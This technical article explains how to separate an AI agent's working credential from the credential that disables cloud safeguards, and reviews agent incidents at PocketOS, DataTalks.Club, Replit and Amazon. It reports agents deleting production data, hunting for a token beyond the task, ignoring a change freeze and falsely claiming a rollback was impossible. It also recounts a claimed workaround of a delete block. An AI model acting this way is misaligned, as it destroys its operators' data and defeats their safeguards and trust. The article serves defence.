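# Separating the credential that acts from the credential that removes safeguards

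## What the two credentials are and why they are kept apart

Separating the credential that acts from the credential that removes safeguards is a security practice for AI agents that work on live computer systems. An *agent* here is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling services. It needs a *credential*, which is a key, token or role session that lets its holder act as an identity with certain permissions. Cloud services and databases offer settings that block or delay destructive operations. Under this practice, the credential an agent works with cannot also switch those settings off. Computer scientists had written down the idea by 1975, as a rule about locks with two keys.

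### One database, two calls

Suppose a company keeps its customer orders in a production database, the live one its shop depends on. The database runs on Amazon RDS, the database hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and has deletion protection turned on. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), nobody can delete a protected database through the web console, the command line or the programming interface until someone modifies it to turn the protection off.

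An agent looks after this database. Its credential can change database settings, because the agent sometimes has to add storage, and can delete databases, because the agent also clears away old test environments. One day the agent mistakes the production database for a leftover test copy and tries to delete it, but gets an error because deletion protection is on. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains how to turn the protection off with `modify-db-instance`, says that this causes no outage, and then gives the command for deleting. The agent can therefore delete the database in two calls, and nobody using the shop would notice anything until the second.

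How much survives depends on the options in the second call. By default, the service removes the automated backups immediately, according to AWS's reference page for that call, *DeleteDBInstance*. The caller can also skip the final snapshot (a last full copy of the data) by setting one parameter. Snapshots that someone took manually remain, and so do backups that the company has replicated to another region. If no such copies exist, AWS advises contacting its support team immediately, since recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

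Security teams already know this sequence from human intruders. A monitoring rule published on detection.fyi, *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, raises an alert when someone turns the setting off, because an adversary with enough privileges can do that just before deleting the database. The alert is useful, but the rule searches recent logs, and an agent can send the delete call a second after turning off protection, so the alert may come too late.

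The company could instead move the permission to modify the database, and with it control of the protection setting, to a second credential held by one of its engineers. The agent keeps the permission to delete. It makes the same mistake, tries to delete the database, and gets the same error. When it tries to turn the protection off, it gets a second error because it lacks the permission, so the orders are still there. The agent can report that it is stuck, and the engineer who reads the report has a chance to see that the name belongs to production. If the deletion was right after all, the engineer turns the protection off and the agent goes ahead, so the two calls now require two parties.

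An agent that isn't allowed to change a database's deletion protection can't add storage either, unless the company provides another way to do it. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS*, which lists everything a permission policy can refer to, has separate entries for modifying and deleting a database, so the company can grant those permissions separately. Deletion protection has no entry of its own because changing it counts as modifying the database. A policy can limit modifications by database engine, storage size or tag, but it cannot allow every modification except a change to deletion protection.

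### The terms, on the same database

An agent does its ordinary work with its *acting credential*. The *removal credential* can switch off or weaken a safeguard, and after the split the engineer holds it. The problem before the split was that one credential served as both, so the agent could also switch off or weaken safeguards.

Deletion protection is a *protective toggle*, a setting that blocks or delays a harmful operation until someone changes it. Other safeguards rely on time, such as *soft delete*, which makes a deletion final only after a waiting period in which someone can undo it. With soft delete, the company might have had a week to restore its orders. A *retention lock* blocks the deletion of data before a set date. The company could lock the database's backups until the end of the year, and the strictest form of lock would prevent the agent, the engineer and the account owner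 from deleting them.

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone, as when the engineer turns the protection off and the agent deletes the database. A *two-person rule* is stricter because it requires two authorised people to take part before an operation goes ahead, so two engineers would satisfy it but an engineer and an agent would not. *Least privilege* means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. It limits what a single credential can do, whereas separation divides permissions between two. Often the agent in a story like the one above has no good reason to be able to delete production databases, and the company should withdraw that permission. Separation matters when the agent's work does require a permission that could do damage.

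When the holder of the removal credential is unavailable, an engineer can use *break-glass* access, an emergency route to extra access that sets off an alarm, expires after a limited time and leads to a review. For example, if the database fails at three in the morning and replacing it requires turning the protection off, the engineer on call can use this route and explain it the next day.

Many companies manage such settings through *infrastructure as code*, which means describing cloud resources in files that a tool such as Terraform applies. Deletion protection is then a line in a file, and anyone who can edit the file and get the tool to apply it can turn the protection off without holding any permission in RDS. A *workaround* gets blocked work done by avoiding the safeguard instead of asking for its removal. The agent might empty the database's tables instead of deleting the database,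 or the engineer, tired of requests, might paste the removal credential into the agent's configuration.

A *sufficient set* is a group of credential holders who can together bring about a given outcome. Before the split, the agent alone was a sufficient set for deleting the orders database. After the split, the agent and the engineer together form one.

### From two keys to control AC-5

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers. Besides least privilege, these include separation of privilege, the principle that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. They credit this observation to R. Needham in 1973 and illustrate it with bank safe-deposit boxes and with nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Different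 programs, organisations or individuals can hold the two keys, so that a single accident, successful trick or betrayal by a keyholder is not enough to open the lock.

That list fits agents fairly well. An agent can make a mistake, as in the story, someone can deceive it by planting instructions in a document it reads, or it can pursue something its operator never asked for. A second key helps in all three cases, even if the company doesn't know in advance which one it will face.

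Commercial computing came to the same idea through efforts to prevent fraud. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policy. It led to a three-day workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. According to the history in Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997), Clark and Wilson treated separation of duty as one of two major defences against fraud and error. They divided a process into steps and had a different person perform each. They also suggested picking those people at random, so that would-be conspirators could not count on being paired. The weakness was that a security administrator had to maintain the separation by hand and remember, for instance, that whoever certified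 a procedure was not allowed to run it.

By 1997 there were several versions of the idea, which Simon and Zurko sorted into two families. Under static separation, nobody may hold both roles, so a person who can create purchase orders can never approve them. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but restricts how they use them. In its simplest form, the person may not have both roles active at the same time. A more elaborate form, which Simon and Zurko named history-based, lets a person take any step in a task but not every step on the same object, so a manager may create orders and approve other people's, but may not approve their own. They considered static separation too rigid to be practical, because people in organisations often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles.

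For agents, the preference should probably be reversed. The simplest dynamic rule would not have protected the orders database, because the agent could take up the role that can modify, turn the protection off, drop that role and take up the one that can delete, without ever holding both at once. A history-based rule would catch this, but only if the record covered the agent across sessions and identities, which is much harder than never granting the permission. Rigidity is also less of a problem with agents, because a company can create a fresh identity for each job an agent does, which it cannot do for its staff.

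Separation of duties is now an official control, listed as AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) better known as SP 800-53. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access authorisations that support the separation. NIST adds that those who administer access control should not also administer audit, and that an organisation has to consider all its systems together because violations can span them. An agent with a well-restricted AWS identity that can also start a deployment pipeline with wider permissions is an example of a violation that spans systems.

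An enhancement to AC-6, NIST's control on least privilege, calls for users with access to security functions to use a separate, non-privileged account for everything else. An administrator who follows this has two credentials and must judge when to switch between them, so the arrangement is no use for an agent if the agent does the switching.

### The test

"Keep the credentials apart" is easy to say, and a company can believe it has done so when it has not. The later sections all apply the same test:

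A safeguard is separated if the acting credential, together with every other credential someone could obtain with it, is not enough to cause the harmful outcome.

The reasoning behind this separation has been studied formally. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) defines a static separation policy as a requirement that at least a certain number of users must cooperate to hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an existing system and examines which groups of participants can bring about an outcome in it. The system it measured was a coding agent. A group is sufficient if the system's rules allow the outcome using only its members, and minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. In the paper's bank example, no group can compensate a client when the case handler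 has no access to payments. If the handler has direct access, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient group. If a separate reviewer is required, the only minimal sufficient group is the handler and the reviewer together.

The same reasoning applies to the orders database, where the harmful outcome is its deletion, *a* is the acting credential, and *r* is the removal credential. The split changes the only minimal sufficient set from {*a*} to {*a*, *r*}, and the safeguard, which failed the test before, now passes.

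It passes if the agent cannot obtain *r*. Let R(*a*) be the acting credential plus every credential its holder can obtain without anyone else making a decision. The safeguard is separated when R(*a*) is not sufficient for the outcome. Finding R(*a*) means asking the same question repeatedly, as Saltzer and Schroeder saw when they considered whether a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file. The first check is whether O'Hara has access, the next is whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For the agent, the questions are whether it can modify the database, whether it can grant itself that permission, and whether it can read the file where the engineer's key is stored or edit the Terraform file and have the change go live without review.

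| What *a* can do | What *r* can do | Minimal sufficient sets | Separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn protection off, delete | (no such credential) | {*a*} | No |
| Delete | Turn protection off | {*a*, *r*} | Yes |
| Delete, read the stored key for *r* | Turn protection off | {*a*}, because it can obtain *r* | No |
| Delete | Turn protection off, delete | {*r*} | Yes |

In the last row, the engineer can delete the database alone. The test allows this because it covers only what the agent can do. A company that also worries about its engineers needs to add a two-person rule.

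Whether a safeguard passes depends on how the outcome is named. Suppose the company had left the agent its permission to modify the database but taken away its permission to delete it. The safeguard would pass for the outcome "the agent deletes the database". But the agent could still turn deletion protection off and leave it off, so the protection would not stop the next mistake by anyone who can delete. If the outcome is "the orders are gone", neither arrangement may help, because an agent with a sufficiently powerful login to the database itself can drop the tables, which deletion protection does not prevent.

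Adding agents does not by itself make a system safer. Chen and colleagues distinguish a new participant who can do the same things independently from one whose contribution the system requires. A second agent with a copy of the first one's permissions is the first kind of participant, so it only adds another agent that can delete the database.

One demonstrated route is enough to prove a failure, but a pass is less certain because the search may have missed a route. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own measurements, where any route they overlooked could only add to the number of sufficient groups. The test also counts participants regardless of how carefully they work, so an engineer who approves every request without reading it still counts as one.

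### Confirmation and authorisation

To delete a database in the AWS console, a user must first type "delete me" into a box. The command-line examples on the same page of AWS's manual have no such step. The test gives the same minimal sufficient set, {*a*}, with or without the box, because the user can confirm the deletion with the same credential used to request it.

A *confirmation* checks that the requester intends the operation. *Authorisation* here requires a decision from another party, who holds a permission the requester lacks. If the requester can answer the check itself and the operation goes ahead, the check is a confirmation. Deletion protection can be either, depending entirely on who holds the permission to turn it off.

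Confirmations do some good, because a tired administrator who has to stop and type may look at the name of the database again. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that features of this sort may give just enough control that any breach is likely to be deliberate rather than accidental, but that it would be wrong to call the result security.

Even that more modest benefit is doubtful with agents. Requiring deliberate steps to prevent accidents assumes that accidents don't come from deliberate steps. The agent in the story deliberately turned off the protection and deleted the database, but it was mistaken about which database it was. Asking the same agent more questions isn't sure to catch this kind of accident, since it may answer all of them from the same mistaken belief.

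The same caution applies to the prompts that many agent programs show their users before running a command. Such a prompt brings in a second party only for commands that pass through it. If the agent can get the same result by another route, and AWS would accept the call, the agent doesn't need the user's consent.

### How agents differ from scripts and administrators

Deletion protection works well against scripts, even when their credentials are far too broad, because a script takes only the steps its author wrote. If those steps don't include a call to turn the protection off, the script stops at the error. An agent chooses its own steps, so it reads the error, works out what would clear it, and may try that next. People use agents largely because they can do this.

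Human administrators also choose their own steps, but they work more slowly and often know things that no file records, such as that the database with "old" in its name has been the live one since the last migration. An agent has to infer which environment it is in from names, configuration files and whatever credentials it finds, and it can infer wrongly. It also acts faster. An administrator making the same mistake usually takes a minute or two between the first command and the second, during which a colleague might ask what is going on.

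## Judging the need from recorded losses

Between July 2025 and April 2026, four agents deleted live data or took down a live service in incidents that the people involved, or the press, described in some detail. Two older losses are also relevant because credentials failed in much the same way, although no agent was involved. An intruder caused one, and engineers running a script caused the other.

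In most of the agent cases, a separate removal credential would not have prevented the loss by itself, because there was no safeguard on the route the agent took. Each verdict below therefore covers both what would have happened if the owner had only split the credentials and what would have happened if the owner had also put a suitable safeguard in place.

### PocketOS and the token on disk

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database with Railway, a hosting company. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a disk attached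 to a service on Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains. Crane complains that Railway never warned him the token could do more, and that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can also create tokens limited to one workspace or project, though he concedes that the easiest path produced a token for the whole account. Those narrower tokens might not have helped much, because a token for managing the domains of live services has to work in production. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

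Railway did have a safeguard against this kind of mistake. When someone deleted a volume in its web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the user could undo it during that time. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands to Railway, which had no such delay. The agent therefore deleted the volume immediately without having to switch off the safeguard. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they didn't prevent the deletion, which also removed the volume's backups.

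When Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while renters were arriving to collect cars. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all of PocketOS's data. He adds that the backups had only looked unavailable, because the deletion had cascaded to them in Railway's records. Someone who reads only Crane's post will therefore get the outcome wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, is also misleading because it lists significant data loss and leaves out the recovery.

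Railway then extended the 48-hour wait to also cover volume deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab says the company now delays the deletion of backups too, and will reconsider how it presents the different tokens.

Splitting the credentials would have changed nothing that day. Even if Railway's API had refused to delete protected volumes and PocketOS had turned the protection on, a separate removal credential would have stopped the agent only if it was stored where the agent could not find it. The agent had already searched files for a token with the access it needed, and the account-wide token it found could very likely have turned the protection off as well. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, such as approval by text message. In the terms used earlier, that is authorisation, with a person holding the removal credential.

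### DataTalks.Club and the approved command

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses on data and machine learning through a platform hosted on AWS. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. Grigorev (2026) writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, but he added it to the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

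Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the real resources it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the infrastructure as if it didn't exist and began creating everything again. Grigorev stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive of his old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described production. Grigorev didn't notice the replacement. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be simpler than deleting resources individually.

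Grigorev writes in his post that he did not stop the command. He says in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he thought the proposal made sense and that he had earlier told the agent not to touch production. He was also running the agent in a mode that skips its permission prompts. Grigorev is an expert who teaches Terraform, but he agreed to a destructive command because he was wrong about what it would destroy.

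The agent ran Terraform and AWS commands from Grigorev's computer and already had access to the whole course platform. Deletion protection was off. The agent deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and the nightly AWS snapshots Grigorev was counting on were deleted with it. He upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

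Afterwards Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, noting that someone can still remove it from the command line. He moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and began testing nightly that a backup could be restored. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. In the Rootly interview he says he gave the new site its own Terraform project but kept everything in one AWS account, because he works alone and did not want the overhead of two.

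If deletion protection had been on, the destroy command would have failed at the database. An agent with Grigorev's access could then have turned the protection off and tried again. If turning it off had required a separate credential kept off that computer, the agent would have had to ask him. He might have looked more closely at a request to unprotect a database, but the request would not have made that likely. He believed that everything on the list was a duplicate, and he could not have told from the error which database it was, because a duplicate built from the same Terraform files would have had the same protection setting.

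A copy that could not be deleted even with his approval was a better defence, and he turned out to have one. AWS held a snapshot that neither his credentials nor the agent's could reach, and it saved the course platform.

### Replit and the freeze made of instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the code. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later "admitted" to panicking, but a model's answer to a question asked after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

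The agent used the access the platform had given it for ordinary work. Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised, so an agent allowed to experiment could also destroy customer records. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a freeze impossible to enforce, so there was no setting for Lemkin to turn on or for anyone to turn off.

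The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he found that it could, according to his post quoted by LatestLY. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said in a post reproduced by The Stack that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Replit began separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

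The separation is now standard on Replit, which says in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. If a user removes a production database, Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because its changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app, and some of those changes delete data. Replit flags these and waits for the user to approve them. The agent can therefore no longer cause that loss alone, but it still can if the user clicks through the warning.

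The freeze would probably have prevented the deletion if it had been a setting that blocked changes to the database and that only Lemkin's credential could lift. Unlike Grigorev, who was ready to say yes, Lemkin had already said no eleven times. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune describes the agent looking for another credential. But Replit's own remedy was simpler than adding a separate credential. It applied least privilege by removing the agent's permission to write to live data, which an app builder's agent seldom needs.

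### Kiro and the role that allowed too much

The Amazon case is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what it was. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an Amazon agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it concluded that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

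In a published reply, Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon calls the newspaper's report of a second outage involving AI tools entirely false. The Standard's account of the dispute includes a similar denial that an AWS spokesperson gave to Reuters.

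Amazon does not deny that the agent was in use. In remarks quoted by Engadget, it says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of another outlet's story, adds that two people normally have to sign off on Kiro's changes and that the agent had its operator's permissions. This account is third-hand, but it fits with Amazon's next step of making peer review mandatory for production access. TechTarget likewise treats the outage as a sign that Amazon's staff did not always review what Kiro produced. Amazon says the event did not affect its storage or database services, but does not explain how its engineers restored the service.

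Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption with the same role. That may well be right. If so, the fault lay in what one credential could do alone, which is a good argument for separation. If Amazon did require two sign-offs, the operator's role could evidently act without them. A separate approval would have helped only if that role had been unable to bypass it. Because so little is known about the role, this verdict is the least certain of the six.

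### Code Spaces and the backup logins

Code Spaces stored source code for its customers and ran on AWS. On 17 June 2014 someone flooded its servers with traffic and demanded a large fee to stop. The same person had got into the company's control panel for Amazon EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, and left messages there. In its statement, which survives in a copy posted by Dissent (2014) in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*, the company did not say how the intruder obtained the login.

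The intruder lacked the company's private keys, so he could not log in to the machines, but he could delete them from the control panel. When staff changed the passwords to shut him out, he started deleting, using backup logins he had already created. By the time the company regained control, he had removed all the disk snapshots, storage buckets and machine images, as well as some of the disks and machines. The episode took twelve hours. The company also lost some or all of what it called its offsite backups.

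Customers could still export their Git repositories and some older Subversion ones, but all their backups were gone. Code Spaces could not afford the repairs and refunds, so it stopped trading and never had the chance to change anything.

Using a second login in the same AWS account as the removal credential would not have protected the company, because the intruder could create his own logins. This is why the test set out earlier counts every credential that someone can obtain. The service would still have gone down if the company had kept backups in an account that the control panel could not administer, but those backups would have survived and the company could have used them to restore its data.

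### Atlassian and the script with two modes

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, had built the functions of an add-on called Insight into one of its own products and wanted to remove the old standalone app from customers' sites. On 5 April 2022 its engineers ran an existing script to delete the app. According to Atlassian's (2022) review, the team that requested the deletion had supplied the identifiers of entire customer sites instead of those of the app. The deletion API accepted both kinds without warning. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

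Atlassian had taken several precautions. Colleagues had reviewed which part of the API the script called and how, but not the list of identifiers. Engineers had tested the script in staging, but the wrong identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not reveal the problem. They had also run it on 30 production sites first. That run caused no trouble because its list of identifiers dated from before the mix-up. Monitoring did not trigger an alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the script started.

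In an explanation quoted by TechRadar, Atlassian said the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently, which the company sometimes has to do for compliance reasons. The engineers ran it in the wrong mode and with the wrong list. The choice of mode matters most for separation because the recoverable mode was a safeguard, and whoever ran the script could skip it by choosing permanent deletion.

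Atlassian recovered the data from backups that it kept for 30 days and that nobody could alter. The recovery was slow because Atlassian had prepared to restore only a few sites at a time. Its first method involved about 70 steps and took around 48 hours per batch. A faster second method, which reused the sites' old identifiers, took about 12 hours per site. The last customers regained access on 18 April, and Atlassian says none of them lost more than five minutes of data.

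Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. In August 2022 it reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites, and in November it said it was developing a feature that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it.

Here, splitting the credentials could have helped without any new safeguard. If permanent deletion had required a credential that the script's operators did not hold, the run would have failed, and someone would have had to ask why a routine clean-up needed it. If the script had then run in recoverable mode, the wrong list would probably still have taken the sites offline, but Atlassian could have restored them much sooner. Whoever held the deletion credential might still have approved its use, since Atlassian's reviewers had approved the script without looking at the part that was wrong.

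### The verdicts

| Case | Safeguard on the route taken | If the owner had only split the credentials | If the owner had also added a suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | None: the 48-hour delay covered only the dashboard | No difference | Stopped only if the removal credential was out of reach |
| DataTalks.Club | None: deletion protection was off and the snapshots went with the database | No difference | Stopped only if the removal credential was out of reach and Grigorev refused |
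| Replit | None: the freeze was an instruction | No difference | Probably stopped |
| Kiro | Apparently a sign-off that the operator's role could bypass | Stopped only if the role could not act without approval (uncertain) | Same |
| Code Spaces | Backups, which the same control panel could delete | Backups saved only if the removal credential was out of reach; outage not prevented | Same |
| Atlassian | A recoverable mode, which the operator could skip | Permanent deletion probably stopped; outage probably not | Same |

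For three of the four agents, splitting the credentials alone would not have reduced the loss. Anyone deploying an agent should therefore first check that a safeguard covers every route to the data, including the API. Splitting the credentials becomes important once the safeguard is on, as it now is for Grigorev.

The cases support keeping a copy of the data beyond the credential's reach more strongly than they support any protective setting. Grigorev and Atlassian recovered because the credential used to delete their data could not destroy every copy. Code Spaces closed because the intruder could delete nearly every copy of its data.

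None of these accounts describes an agent that switched off a protective toggle and then deleted what the toggle protected, as in the orders database example. The PocketOS agent came closest when it searched for a token that would let it delete. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev retells a story he saw on social media, in which someone blocked OpenAI's coding agent Codex from using a delete command and it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. If the story is true, Codex worked around the block without switching it off.

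Such a small collection could easily miss a case in which an agent removed a safeguard before deleting data. People write about agents that destroy a company's data but rarely about agents that stop at an error message, so most cases in which deletion protection worked go unreported. An agent that turned the protection off and deleted the database it was supposed to delete would not make the news either.

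Most of the accounts also come from people or companies with something to defend. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, Railway sells the service that deleted his data, and Amazon sells Kiro. Grigorev, who blames himself, is the exception. Wide coverage adds little independent evidence, because the articles about Kiro rely on one newspaper report and Amazon's response to it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings* quotes the same company statement that Dissent copied.

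The four incidents also don't give a failure rate, because none of these sources includes a count of the agents that ran over the same period with permission to delete production data.

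## Listing the safeguards and the permission that turns each one off

Grigorev's deletion protection was off, and Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the API. Anyone who had listed the safeguards before the agent started work could have found both gaps. A company also needs to know which permission turns each safeguard off so that it can move that permission to the removal credential.

### Drawing up the list for one account

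The list should start from the outcome the company fears, which for the shop in the first section is losing its customer orders. Someone writes down every place that holds the orders, such as the production database, its automated backups, any manual snapshots, copies in another region and files exported to storage. Next to each place, they note what would block or undo its deletion and whether that safeguard is on today. This can depend on how someone created the resource. AWS turns on deletion protection by default when a user picks the "production" option in its web console, but a database created from a Terraform file may not have it.

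The providers offer ways to check the current state of many safeguards at once. AWS's ready-made compliance rule *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* flags databases that lack deletion protection. It reports some databases in Aurora clusters as not applicable, because Aurora, Amazon's own database engine, keeps the setting on the cluster. Someone therefore has to check the clusters too. According to Microsoft's *az lock*, the command `az lock list` lists the locks on Azure, and Google Cloud has a similar command for the liens described below.

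The next step is to find the call that changes each setting and look up the permission it requires. AWS publishes a reference of actions and conditions for each service, including a version that a script can read. The permission usually has the same name as the call, but AWS warns that one permission sometimes covers several calls and that some calls need several permissions.

Finally, someone has to check what else that permission allows. If the agent needs it for ordinary work, moving it to another credential will also stop the agent from doing some of that work.

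### Twelve common safeguards

Each of the first six safeguards in this table has its own permission, which a company can usually withhold without affecting the agent's work. The next four share a permission with routine changes. Nobody can remove the last two before a set date, apart from the exceptions given.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Permission that removes it | Does ordinary work need that permission? | Can anyone remove it early? |
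|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudFormation termination protection (AWS) | Deleting a stack of resources | `cloudformation:UpdateTerminationProtection` | No | Yes |
| Delete lock (Azure) | Deleting a resource through Azure's management interface | `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/*` | No | Yes |
| Project lien (Google Cloud) | Deleting a whole project | `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens` | No | Yes |
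| S3 Object Lock, governance mode (AWS) | Deleting or overwriting a version of a file before a date | `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` | No | Yes |
| S3 legal hold (AWS) | The same, with no end date | `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` | Only if the agent places holds | Yes |
| Backup vault lock, governance mode (AWS) | Deleting backups or changing how long they last | `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` | No | Yes |
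| RDS deletion protection (AWS) | Deleting a database | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | Yes, for resizing | Yes |
| Aurora deletion protection (AWS) | Deleting a database cluster | `rds:ModifyDBCluster` | Yes, for changing cluster settings | Yes |
| RDS automated backups (AWS) | Losing data for good after a bad change | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` to shorten retention, `rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup` to delete | Yes for the first, no for the second | Yes |
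| Compute Engine deletion protection (Google Cloud) | Deleting a virtual machine | `compute.instances.create`, though sources conflict | Yes, for creating machines | Yes |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode (AWS) | Deleting or overwriting a version of a file before a date | None | No | Only by closing the account |
| Backup vault lock, compliance mode (AWS) | Deleting backups or changing how long they last | None after a grace time of at least three days | No | Only during the grace time or by closing the account |

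### Safeguards with their own permission

These are the easiest to separate, but several of them protect less than their names suggest.

CloudFormation is AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, and a stack is a group of resources that it creates and deletes together. Termination protection, which is off by default, blocks attempts to delete the stack. According to AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted*, changing this setting requires a permission that does nothing else, so an agent can update stacks without it. But a stack can contain other stacks, and if an update removes one of them, CloudFormation deletes it despite the protection. An agent that is allowed to edit and apply the template can therefore delete part of a protected stack.

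An Azure lock can cover a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and everything inside inherits it. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* explains that a lock overrides the permissions of every user. To remove it, a user needs access to `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/*`, which the Owner and User Access Administrator roles include. If a company makes its agent an Owner, the credential the agent acts with can also remove the lock.

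Azure's locks apply only to requests that go through its management interface, called the control plane, and not to requests sent directly to a service, on the data plane. In Microsoft's example, a control-plane command to delete a file share in a locked storage account fails, but the equivalent data-plane command succeeds. Similarly, a read-only lock on a SQL server protects the server from deletion, but users can still delete the rows in its databases. The inventory therefore has to show which of the two interfaces each safeguard covers. PocketOS discovered a similar distinction between Railway's dashboard and its API.

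Locks can also interfere with useful work. A read-only lock on a resource group prevents anyone from starting the virtual machines in it. A delete lock on the group where Azure Backup keeps its restore points makes backups fail, because the service can hold only 18 restore points and the lock stops it from deleting old ones.

A Google Cloud project is a container for related resources, and a lien blocks its deletion. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* lists a dedicated role, Project lien modifier, that carries the permission to remove a lien, but adds that other roles may include the same permission. Checking that the agent lacks that one role is therefore not enough to show that it can't remove the lien. A lien can block only the deletion of the project itself, so an agent could still delete every database inside.

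A separate permission is most useful when it is required to remove protection but not to add it. S3, AWS's file storage service, partly works this way. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, anyone who can set a retention period on a file can also extend it, but shortening it in governance mode takes an additional bypass permission. An agent that uploads backups can therefore lock them without being able to unlock them. S3's legal holds work differently. The same permission places and removes them, so an agent that can place holds on its backups can also release them.

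### Working through Amazon RDS

The orders agent could add storage with the first command here and turn off deletion protection with the second.

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier orders --allocated-storage 200
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier orders --no-deletion-protection
```

AWS accepts or refuses a request by comparing it with the policies that apply to the caller. Each statement in a policy names actions, the resources they apply to and, optionally, conditions. A condition tests a value that AWS supplies under a name called a *condition key*. Both commands use the action `rds:ModifyDBInstance` on the same database, so a policy could treat them differently only through a condition.

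AWS's authorisation reference lists keys for this action that cover the size of the machine, the database engine and name, the amount of storage, encryption, disk speed, whether the database runs in several availability zones, whether RDS manages the main password, the network and various tags. There is no key for deletion protection or for how long RDS keeps automated backups. `rds:ModifyDBCluster`, which controls the same protection for Aurora, has no such key either.

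A condition on storage size would not solve the problem, because one request can change several settings. The agent could add storage in a way that meets the condition and turn off deletion protection in the same call.

With permissions alone, the company must therefore either allow both changes to this database or forbid both. It can divide the permission by database instead of by setting, so that the agent can modify databases tagged "test" but not those tagged "production". Someone else then has to resize the production database.

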